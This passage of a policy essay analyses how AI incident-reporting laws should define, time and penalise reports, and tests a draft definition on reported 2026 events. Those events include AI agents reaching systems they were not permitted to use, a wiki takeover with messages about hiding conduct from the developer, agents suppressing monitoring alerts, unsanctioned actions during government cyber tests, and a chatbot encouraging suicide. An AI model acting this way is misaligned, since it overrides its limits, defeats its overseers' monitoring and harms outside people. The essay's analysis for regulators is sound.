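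HHS changed what the hospital had to prove, though the 2009 rule had already put the burden of proof on it. The hospital could previously prevail by arguing about what might happen to the patient, which nobody could observe. It now needs evidence about what happened to the data, and loses if it has none. This mattered when ransomware reached hospitals, because a hospital could argue that criminals who had locked its files had not necessarily read them. HHS advised in 2016 that it would presume a breach in such cases, because the attackers had taken control of the data.

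After the change, reported breaches affecting fewer than 500 people rose from about 21,000 in 2012 to about 63,000 in 2018, according to HHS's annual figures, while larger breaches rose from about 220 to about 300. This pattern fits the theory, because small lapses were the easiest for a hospital to dismiss as harmless. But it is weak evidence that the change caused the rise, because hospitals were moving to electronic records in the same years, enforcement was becoming more visible, and no comparable group of hospitals stayed under the old rule.

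A presumption reduces p, the company's chance of defending its label, but does not change q or F. With q at 20% and F at $1 million, cutting p from 50% to 10% raises the expected penalty from $100,000 to $180,000, still well below an R of $500,000. Adding a presumption to SB 53 could therefore have little effect on a company determined to stay silent. It would instead affect companies that intend to comply but whose lawyers find the definition unclear.

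The documentation requirement may matter more than the arithmetic. A hospital that decides not to notify has to document its assessment and keep the record for six years. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to write down, at the time, why an escape did not qualify. The regulator could ask for that record later, and few people want to sign a document that their colleagues' messages contradict.

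An AI law could presume that an agent's use of any system outside its approved list is reportable. The developer could rebut the presumption with logs that the agent could not change, showing what the agent could reach, whose system it was, and what it read or altered. The law should not adopt HIPAA's fourth factor, the extent to which the risk has been mitigated. It makes sense to excuse a hospital that retrieves a lost file, because retrieval protects the patient, but an authority that wants to learn how agents escape also needs reports of the escapes that developers contained.

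### When the clock starts

A deadline begins with some event, and a company that controls the event controls the deadline. Most rules begin with a state of knowledge.

| Rule | What starts the clock | How a company could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Becoming "aware" of a personal data breach | Investigate slowly |
| HIPAA | The day the organisation knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Dispute what diligence required |
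| The 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | A reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | Dispute when the belief became reasonable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Doubt that the system caused the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred | Postpone the determination |

The GDPR also presumes that a company must report a personal data breach, requiring it to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. European regulators treat a company as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation before that point, which gives the company a reason to prolong it.

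The AI Act leaves more room for delay than the GDPR, because a provider can doubt whether its system contributed to a harm, while a company can be certain of a data breach without knowing who will suffer. The provider's doubt may postpone the AI Act's 15-day deadline, but it does not stop the GDPR's 72-hour deadline if personal data has leaked.

Regulators have responded to slow investigations by asking when the company should have known about the incident. On 26 December 2018 Twitter received a report of a bug that had exposed some users' protected posts. By 3 January its American staff had concluded that the event might be reportable. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users, did not learn of it until 7 January because nobody had added its data protection officer to the internal ticket. The subsidiary notified the Irish regulator the next day and argued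 that the 72-hour notification period had only just begun. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 in December 2020.

A larger American case concerned the label itself. In April 2021 an outsider warned Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, of a possible intrusion. The company soon found malicious code on a device that staff used to connect remotely. Its exchanges had to contact the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) immediately, unless they could immediately conclude that the effect was trivial. The company spent four days assessing the intrusion and then classified it as *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. In May 2024 it agreed to pay $10 million. The SEC did not need to show that the intrusion was serious, because the company had taken four days to conclude that it was trivial.

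A "should have known" standard works only if the company had some duty to look. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and Hoefer notes that the police criticised the delay. An authority could not easily say when Anthropic should have known, since no rule sets how often a developer must check what its test agents have sent to outsiders. A drafter could require developers to review outside contacts within, for example, seven days, and count the reporting deadline from the end of that period.

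Staged reporting lets a company notify regulators before it knows enough to write a full report, which removes another reason for delay. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have had to give a warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products, a fuller notification at 72 hours and a final report subject to a 14-day limit, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The GDPR also lets a company supply information in phases. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a 24-hour notice for national security threats from AI, after which the government would have powers to investigate the cause.

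DORA requires a financial firm to send an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But if the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification. A firm that can justify classifying late therefore still meets the deadline. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the initial notice when an agent has reached a system it had no permission to use, before any classification.

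Penalties for lateness need care, because a company that has missed a deadline faces a new calculation. Let L be the fine for filing late. The company will now come forward only if

qF > R + L.

If the fine for a late report is as large as the fine for a missing one, L equals F and the condition cannot hold, since q is never more than 1. A company that missed the deadline by a day would then do best not to report at all.

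Daily fines have the same problem unless concealment costs much more than lateness. Suppose a late filer pays a per day of delay, and a company that the regulator catches pays b per day. Over d days, filing beats silence when

d(qb − a) > R,

which is impossible unless b is greater than a/q. With q at 20%, the daily fine for concealment has to be more than five times the fine for lateness. With a at $10,000, b at $100,000 and R at $500,000, silence is still cheaper for the first 50 days. Adding a fixed penalty of $2.5 million for concealment would close that gap, because 20% of it equals R. SB 53 distinguishes only loosely between the two by letting a court set the fine according to severity, within the same $1 million limit.

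### Companies that chose a milder label

The best-known punishment for relabelling was given to an individual, Uber's security chief Joe Sullivan. In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken a large amount of its data, which turned out to cover about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an older breach at the company. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, which made the theft look like research on paper.

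Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later. The company paid $148 million in September 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Sullivan* in March 2025. Sullivan had argued that the agreements authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges held that permission granted afterwards could not authorise the access. Drafters of AI definitions can use the same principle, since a developer whose agent enters another company's computers might then persuade the victim to sign up as a "testing partner". A definition that depends on authorisation should state that only permission given before the access counts.

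Sullivan's conviction does not mean that hiding an incident is generally a crime. He was convicted of obstructing a pending federal investigation and concealing a felony committed by human hackers. If an agent breaks into a company by itself, it is unclear whether anyone has committed a felony. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and lawyers debating whether existing computer crime law applies to the developer. An executive who concealed an agent's break-in might therefore have a defence that Sullivan lacked.

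On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, on time but left out the dragging, and left it out again in a follow-up report. A law firm that General Motors hired to investigate found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging by the day after the crash.

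This crash was indisputably reportable, so a better definition would have changed nothing. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's utilities regulator collected a further $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions.

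Losing its driverless permits hurt Cruise more. California's motor vehicle department suspended them within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. AI developers have no comparable licence to lose, so an incident law has to deter them with fines and personal liability. The Cruise case is also a reason for a specific reporting form, because an omission is easier to prove when the form requires a list of every contact between the vehicle and a person, in sequence, than when it asks for a "summary".

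In October 2024 the SEC brought cases against four technology companies over how they had described intrusions connected to SolarWinds, a software supplier whose updates hackers had corrupted.

| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described cyber risks as hypothetical | It had suffered two intrusions, with gigabytes of data taken | $4 million |
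| Avaya | The intruder accessed a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | It had found an intrusion of its own | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Disclosed an intrusion but not its full extent | The intruder had taken source code and many encrypted passwords | $990,000 |

None of the companies admitted or denied the findings. Avaya's statement is the most instructive, because it may have been literally true of the emails but misled by leaving out other material the attackers had accessed. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing the victims of an attack over details that investors would not have cared about. Their objection is reasonable for Mimecast, which had disclosed a good deal, but weaker for Unisys, which described intrusions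 as a possibility when it had already had two.

These cases depend on securities law, which governs what companies tell investors and does not require a report to a safety authority. A private developer can avoid most of it. Enforcement also varies with the SEC's leadership. In November 2025 the agency dropped its separate case against SolarWinds and the company's security chief. A company estimating F ten years ahead has to allow for the chance that the regulator will stop pursuing such cases.

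### Lowering the cost of a report

If legislators cannot raise q or F enough, they can reduce R. A candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may fear this more than they need to, but they act on the R they expect. Starks (2026), in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, reported that Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, complained that industry misunderstands what the bureau does with incident data.

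The smallest protection is a rule that filing is not an admission, like those covering medical device reports in the United States and incident reports in the EU. It stops a plaintiff from arguing that the company conceded fault by filing, but not from reading the report and using the facts in it. Confidentiality, which California also provides, adds more protection.

Congress went further in its 2022 law on critical infrastructure. A plaintiff cannot use a report under that law as evidence, or obtain documents that a company created solely to prepare it. Government agencies may not base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. Anyone who could otherwise have demanded the company's original logs and emails still can. This is a sound approach for AI incidents because it removes the penalty for writing the report and leaves the company answerable for what happened.

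Aviation has the most generous scheme and the longest experience. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as an independent recipient of the reports. NASA removes names before it shares any information.

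A pilot who files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

That success may not transfer easily. An individual pilot's R is mostly the risk of losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that risk. An AI developer's R includes bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits by victims, which no agency controls. Suppose regulators account for $100,000 of an R of $500,000. If they grant complete immunity, R falls to $400,000, and the developer still does better by keeping quiet if the expected penalty for not reporting is $200,000.

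### The White House offer

The White House backed its October demand for immediate reports with threats. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the White House task force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. A month later, the task force turned to incentives.

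The task force met on 12 November, and no official text of its recommendation appears to be public. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites an anonymous official who said the task force had urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for 12 months or more so that AI companies would report serious incidents, because old enforcement standards might discourage sharing. Other outlets describe different beneficiaries. The Express Tribune, carrying a Reuters story based on a spokesperson's statement, referred to protecting critical infrastructure providers that come forward about attacks. A summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) mentions companies affected by AI-driven attacks, with flexibility for those that report voluntarily and in good faith.

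After an event like the Hugging Face break-in, protecting the victims of attacks would help Hugging Face, while protecting AI companies that report incidents would also help OpenAI. The case for protecting a victim is much stronger, because the victim did not create the danger and may have information that would protect others.

EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the November talks discussed possible approaches but created no new legal protection. Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026) reports that a memo dated 7 December told agencies to spend 12 months encouraging voluntary reports and to propose ways of easing liability. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026) presents the memo as a stopgap in case Congress does not renew the 2015 Cybersecurity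 Information Sharing Act, whose liability protections expire on 11 December. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that industry groups want those protections to last until 2035.

The argument for immunity is that a regulator cannot punish what it never hears about. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an exchange in which companies get protection from liability in return for audits, disclosure and other safeguards. If q is 5%, a regulator that gives up its fines loses little revenue and may learn of many more events. The argument is strongest for near misses, where no victim needs compensation.

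The objection to immunity is that a developer that ran a reckless test could escape the consequences by filing promptly, so it would have less reason to build a secure test environment in the first place. Victims would bear the losses if the protection also blocked their claims. Voluntary schemes may also produce too few reports. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, but Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, in a statement published by LawAI, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

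A report's purpose should determine how much protection it gets. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying reporting rules to their public purposes. A notice meant to warn others can get broad protection because its value depends on speed, while a full investigation that may lead to penalties should get little. Even the aviation scheme would probably have excluded the Hugging Face break-in, which caused real damage to an outsider and followed a deliberate decision to turn off the models' filters. A safe harbour for AI should also end if the company leaves out a material fact, as Cruise did, and it should never reduce what a victim can recover.

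Federal relief has limited reach because a memo to federal agencies does not bind California's Attorney General, the European Commission or a private plaintiff.

Protecting only voluntary reports could also make relabelling worse. The December memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. If agencies limit protection to reports of those incidents, a developer that argues an escape is not a critical safety incident can avoid the mandatory report and, if it then chooses to disclose, get federal protection that a mandatory filer lacks. Agencies can prevent this by giving the same protection to any timely and complete report, whether or not the law required it.

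## A draft definition tested on incidents of 2026

Penalties for failing to report and protection for reports work only if people can tell which events they must report. The draft below combines the earlier choices in a little over 200 words. It assumes that other parts of the law define "developer", set the penalties and let courts review the authority's decisions.

> 1. A developer must send the authority a short notice within 72 hours if anyone copies its model's weights without permission, or if a model that the developer or its contractor operates (a) uses or tries to use a system, account or data that the developer had not listed by name before the run, or (b) alters or disables a log or monitor without permission.
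> 2. A developer must send a full report within 15 days if it has information suggesting that anyone's use of its model may have caused or contributed to a death, a hospital stay or a loss above $500,000, whatever the other causes and whoever approved the model's output.
> 3. A developer must also send a notice, within 72 hours, of any other event in operating its models that a competent safety engineer at another company would expect the authority to want to know about. Paragraph 1 does not limit this paragraph.
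> 4. The authority must presume that paragraph 1 applies unless logs that the model could not change show otherwise. A developer need not send notice of blocked attempts that a test aimed to provoke.
> 5. Each deadline runs from when the developer knew the facts, or would have known them by reviewing its models' outside contacts every seven days.
> 6. The developer classifies an event first. The authority may reclassify any event, including one that nobody reported, and must publish its reasons.
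> 7. Events in one run count as one incident.

| Paragraph | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 | To rely on acts that logs can show, so that nobody has to find an injury or work out what the model intended. "By name" prevents a developer from listing "the internet". |
| 2 | To set low harm thresholds and include customers' use of the model. The causal wording follows the American rules on medical devices, and the closing words remove the "user error" defence. |
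| 3 | To cover failures that nobody foresaw, using an outside engineer's view to reduce bias. |
| 4 | To make the party that holds the logs prove that nothing reportable happened, and to excuse routine tests. |
| 5 | To stop a developer from gaining time by investigating slowly or not looking. |
| 6 | To get a quick decision from the company without making it final. |
| 7 | To fix the number of incidents before either side knows which number suits it. |

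The draft definition does not use the terms "serious", "significant", "malicious", "deceptive" or "loss of control". It also omits "malfunction", so a harmful event counts under paragraph 2 even if the model worked as designed.

### How to test a draft

A drafter can find out cheaply whether other people read the words the same way.

1. Collect past events, about half of them near the line, and write a one-page summary of the undisputed facts of each.
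2. Write the strongest reading of the definition for every party with a stake in the label.
3. Give the summaries and the arguments to readers who did not work on the draft. Each classifies every event alone, without seeing anyone else's answers, names the phrase that decided it, and guesses how many of the others will agree.
4. Measure the agreement and rewrite the phrases that divided the readers.
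5. Test the new wording on events the drafters have not used yet, since they may have fitted the words to the old ones.

It helps to show some readers only the developer's argument and others only the authority's. If the two groups interpret a phrase in opposite ways, lawyers for the two sides probably will too.

The second step takes the most work. In the case of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, OpenAI could argue that its agents did not break in because the site lets anyone edit it. The site's owner could answer that the invitation was for programmers and lapsed when the moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, a date given in Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Under the draft, the authority can ignore both arguments, because the question is whether OpenAI had listed the site for its agents.

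Raw agreement makes a definition look clearer than it is, because two people who guessed would sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of events on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "reportable". Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

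In this invented example, two readers classify 40 events.

| | Reader B: reportable | Reader B: not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: reportable | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Reader A: not reportable | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The readers agree on 30 of the 40 events, so pₒ is 0.75. Reader A calls 40% of the events reportable and reader B 45%. By chance they would both answer "reportable" 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of the time and "not reportable" 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the time, so pₑ is 0.51. Kappa is therefore 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49. This is "moderate" agreement on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch suggested in 1977, though they admitted that its boundaries were arbitrary. With only 40 events the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

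The ten disagreements matter more to a drafter than the score, because if the readers blame the same phrase for seven of them, the drafter knows to rewrite that phrase.

Kappa is most useful for a narrow definition. Suppose two readers agree that 36 of 40 events are not reportable, and each marks a different two of the remaining four as reportable. They agree on 90% of the events, but pₑ is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. They never agree that any event is reportable. Kappa is unstable when nearly all the answers are the same, which is another reason to choose events near the definition's boundary.

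A definition can have a high kappa and still be bad, since readers could agree perfectly that SB 53 leaves out an event the state badly needs to know about. Before anyone classifies the events, the drafters should list the ones the authority ought to hear about, so that they can compare the readers' answers with that list as well as with each other.

No published study appears to have measured how often independent people agree when they classify AI incidents under a legal definition. The OECD's monitor comes closest to showing the reasoning, because it publishes an explanation with each label. Its entry *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) covers several news articles about the same event. The explanation for one article is that no harm had occurred, so the event was not an incident. The explanation for another is that the government's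 action pointed to a credible risk of misuse. Both articles are labelled "hazard", but the labels come from the same monitor, so they are weak evidence that two lawyers would agree.

### Five events from 2026

Anthropic's test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, and the State Department processed none of them, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The applications caused no injury and none of the four results in the EU definition. SB 53 has no category for them either, unless the state could show that the model deceived Anthropic. The White House called reporting such events an obligation, but its statement mentioned no penalty.

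The draft requires a notice under paragraph 1(a). Anthropic could object that the form was open to the public, but under the draft it matters only whether Anthropic had listed the site. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes the model as submitting the form "when it should not have". Anthropic's remaining argument would be that its list covered the real form, which would be true if the practice page had been part of the same website and Anthropic had listed the whole site.

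The deadline matters more than the label. Under paragraph 5, Anthropic would have had to notify the authority of the May application by 10 June at the latest, and of the August ones by 10 September. It told the State Department on 8 October.

Thousands of OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on a German wiki, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), while the researchers who found them told Reuters they had counted more than 15,000 edits. If a definition had set the threshold at 16,000, the parties could have disputed whether the incident met it. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the activity ran from May to June and that nobody detected it until late August. But Reuters' sources said on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier. If a reporting deadline starts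 when the company knows, whether OpenAI was late could depend on which account is correct.

OpenAI filed a report with the EU, but the law probably did not require one. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. The Commission could argue that filling someone's website with thousands of messages is "serious harm to property", but its own draft guidance makes that difficult. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the guidance considers how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. The wiki was dormant, and its moderator could delete the pages. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there had been "many losses of control recently",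 but the Act's definition does not include loss of control as a category.

OpenAI did not report another incident, known as RubyGems after a library of software for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes this as a failure to make a required report, but concedes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be. OpenAI apparently judged one incident reportable and the other not, under the same definition and within a few months. Bastians and Herbosch warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. That investigation may produce the first official interpretation of the definition.

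Mission Local reported that California's law did not cover the wiki. The state's best argument would be deception, since some of the messages were about hiding the agents' conduct from OpenAI, but it would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The draft requires a notice under paragraph 1(a) by 10 June at the latest, twelve weeks before Reuters published its story.

**The monitoring alerts.** According to the California lawsuit that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. None of the harms listed in the EU definition followed, so that definition does not apply. As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI might have to consider whether this was a "serious cybersecurity breach", but as far as the lawsuit's account shows, nobody outside the company was affected.

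This is California's strongest case of the five. The agents were working inside the company, not in a test designed to provoke deception, so the evaluation clause doesn't help OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that an agent deceives nobody by turning off an alert to finish its task. The state would answer that alerts exist to inform the developer, so suppressing one withholds information from the developer. As usual, OpenAI's safer argument is that the event did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

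Paragraph 1(b) of the draft covers an agent that "disables" a monitor. The phrase "were able to" leaves unclear whether the agents did this in ordinary work or OpenAI only found that they could. If they only could, the duty to notify would depend on the general clause in paragraph 3. Paragraph 5 requires a weekly review of outside contacts but not of the monitors, so a developer whose agents had turned off the alerts could truthfully claim that it did not know. Paragraph 5 should require both.

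**The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems.** Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents got into the systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights. SB 53 does not apply because its category for outside intrusions covers only model weights.

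The EU definition is harder to rule out. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a customer could argue that the leak infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". However, the AI system that led to the leak was Cathedral's, so it is doubtful that Anthropic would have a duty to report under the AI Act. European data protection law could still require Anthropic to give notice.

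As the target of the intrusion, Anthropic would have nothing to report under the draft, because nobody copied its weights and its office software is not a model. Paragraph 2 might still apply to the developer of whatever model Cathedral used, if the intrusion cost Anthropic more than $500,000. If Cathedral used one of Anthropic's own models, Anthropic would then have to report the intrusion as that model's developer.

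**A death linked to a chatbot.** According to Boone, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it coaches people to kill themselves or others. Suppose a man discusses suicide with a chatbot for several weeks, the chatbot encourages him, and he kills himself. His death is the gravest harm in the five cases, yet SB 53 probably does not cover it. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and nobody stole or altered the model. His family could argue that a chatbot that breaks its maker's rules on suicide is out of control, and SB 53's loss-of-control category requires only one death. But a judge is more likely to take "loss of control" to mean that a model escapes or resists its developer than that it gives harmful answers.

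Under the EU definition, the company would argue that the man's own decision broke the causal link and that the chatbot had not malfunctioned. There is a strong counterargument to the first claim, because the Act covers incidents that lead to harm "indirectly". The duty to report would fall on the model's developer under Article 55, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

The draft requires a full report if the company has information suggesting that the chatbot may have contributed. The company could argue that a relative's complaint is only an allegation. The American rule on automated vehicles avoids that dispute by counting allegations as notice, and paragraph 2 would be clearer if it did the same.

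The table gives the most likely result under each text and the words on which the dispute would turn.

| Event | SB 53 | EU definition | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | No: "deceptive techniques" | No: "serious harm to property" | Notice: "listed by name" |
| German wiki | No: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable, though OpenAI filed: "serious harm to property" | Notice: "listed by name" |
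| Monitoring alerts | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No: no listed result | Notice if the agents did it: "disables" |
| Intrusion at Anthropic | No: access to weights | Doubtful: "fundamental rights" | Not from Anthropic: "its model" |
| Chatbot death | Probably not: "loss of control" | Probably yes: "indirectly leads to" | Full report: "information suggesting" |

These classifications come from one person, so they can identify the disputed words but not how often readers would disagree about them. The comparison with SB 53 also unfairly favors the draft, because its wording takes account of events that SB 53's drafters had not seen. Events not used in writing the draft are a better test, and they reveal three of its faults.

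### Where the draft fails

The draft covers some events that hardly matter. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that OpenAI found its agents had looked at public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and at US Census Bureau data, with no sign that they had compromised anything. Unless OpenAI had listed those sites, paragraph 1(a) would require a notice for each visit, and the authority would learn little from these notices.

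An exemption for reading public pages would solve this, but it could leave some failures unreported. If a test environment is supposed to have no internet access, a visit to any public page shows that it has failed. The timeline also includes a case in which Google's Gemini found passwords and credentials in a public repository and used them to get into two companies. A developer relying on the exemption would start by describing such an episode as reading. It would be safer to keep these visits reportable and let developers put a week's worth of them on one form.

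The draft misses a more important event. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the test. Paragraph 3 applies only to models that the developer operates itself. Paragraph 1 also covers models that the developer's contractors operate, but AISI would not ordinarily count as Anthropic's contractor. Anthropic would therefore have had nothing to report unless someone was badly hurt or lost more than $500,000.

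Without the limit, a developer would have to report every time a customer's agent visited an unlisted website, which could mean millions of notices. Adding "or that an evaluator operates under an agreement with the developer" would cover AISI's test without covering customers. The developer would then depend on the evaluator to tell it what had happened, so the agreement should require the evaluator to do so within a day or two.

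The draft also lets developers interpret the word "run" in paragraph 7 in their own favour. AISI counted 43 runs, nine of which went wrong, so by its count there were nine incidents. A developer facing a fine for each incident would describe the whole test as one run. OpenAI could make the same argument about two months of activity on the wiki, if the agents all belonged to one training programme. The drafter could define a run as everything that follows from one launch command, but modern systems launch thousands of agents automatically, so a developer might then owe thousands of notices for a single mistake.

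This is the same kind of dispute as the one over the World Trade Center's "occurrences", and a better definition of "run" is unlikely to end it. The drafter can leave both sides little to gain from counting differently by basing the fine on how many days the developer stayed silent and requiring each notice to state how many agents and outside systems were involved.

### How many reports to expect

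Estimates of the load depend on how often a company's agents use something they were not supposed to use, and no company has published that figure. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and complained in a letter that the company's reply had not addressed the question (Casar, 2026).

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) provides a starting point for estimating the number of notices. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%. A second stage found the four intrusions the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Paragraph 1 covers much milder events, so the number of notices would lie between four and 9.2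 million.

The following estimate assumes that those transcripts represent one year's work, that five developers are of similar size, and that each event needs its own notice, which an official reads in 15 minutes. It also assumes that each developer files 50 full reports a year under paragraph 2, each taking an official 20 hours, and that an official works 1,700 hours a year.

| Share of flagged transcripts needing a notice | Notices per developer per year | Notices per week from all five | Officials needed |
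|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 92 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 88 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 885 | 9.7 |

The lowest row is close to the more than 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted. Handling even the highest row would take only about ten officials. Developers could reduce this workload by grouping routine events and giving their agents accurate lists of permitted systems.

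Full reports take up about three officials in every row, but that figure depends on the least reliable assumption in the estimate, that each developer files 50. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, and each year some of them will die or go to hospital for reasons that a relative connects with the chatbot. If each developer had 1,000 such cases, the five would file 5,000 full reports, and the authority would need about 59 officials to review them.

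Raising the threshold from one death to several would cut the number of reports but would exclude the case of the man and the chatbot. It would be better to require only a short notice under paragraph 2 when a customer was using the model, and to let the authority demand a full report if the notice suggests that the model played a real part. One official could read 5,000 such notices in less than a year.
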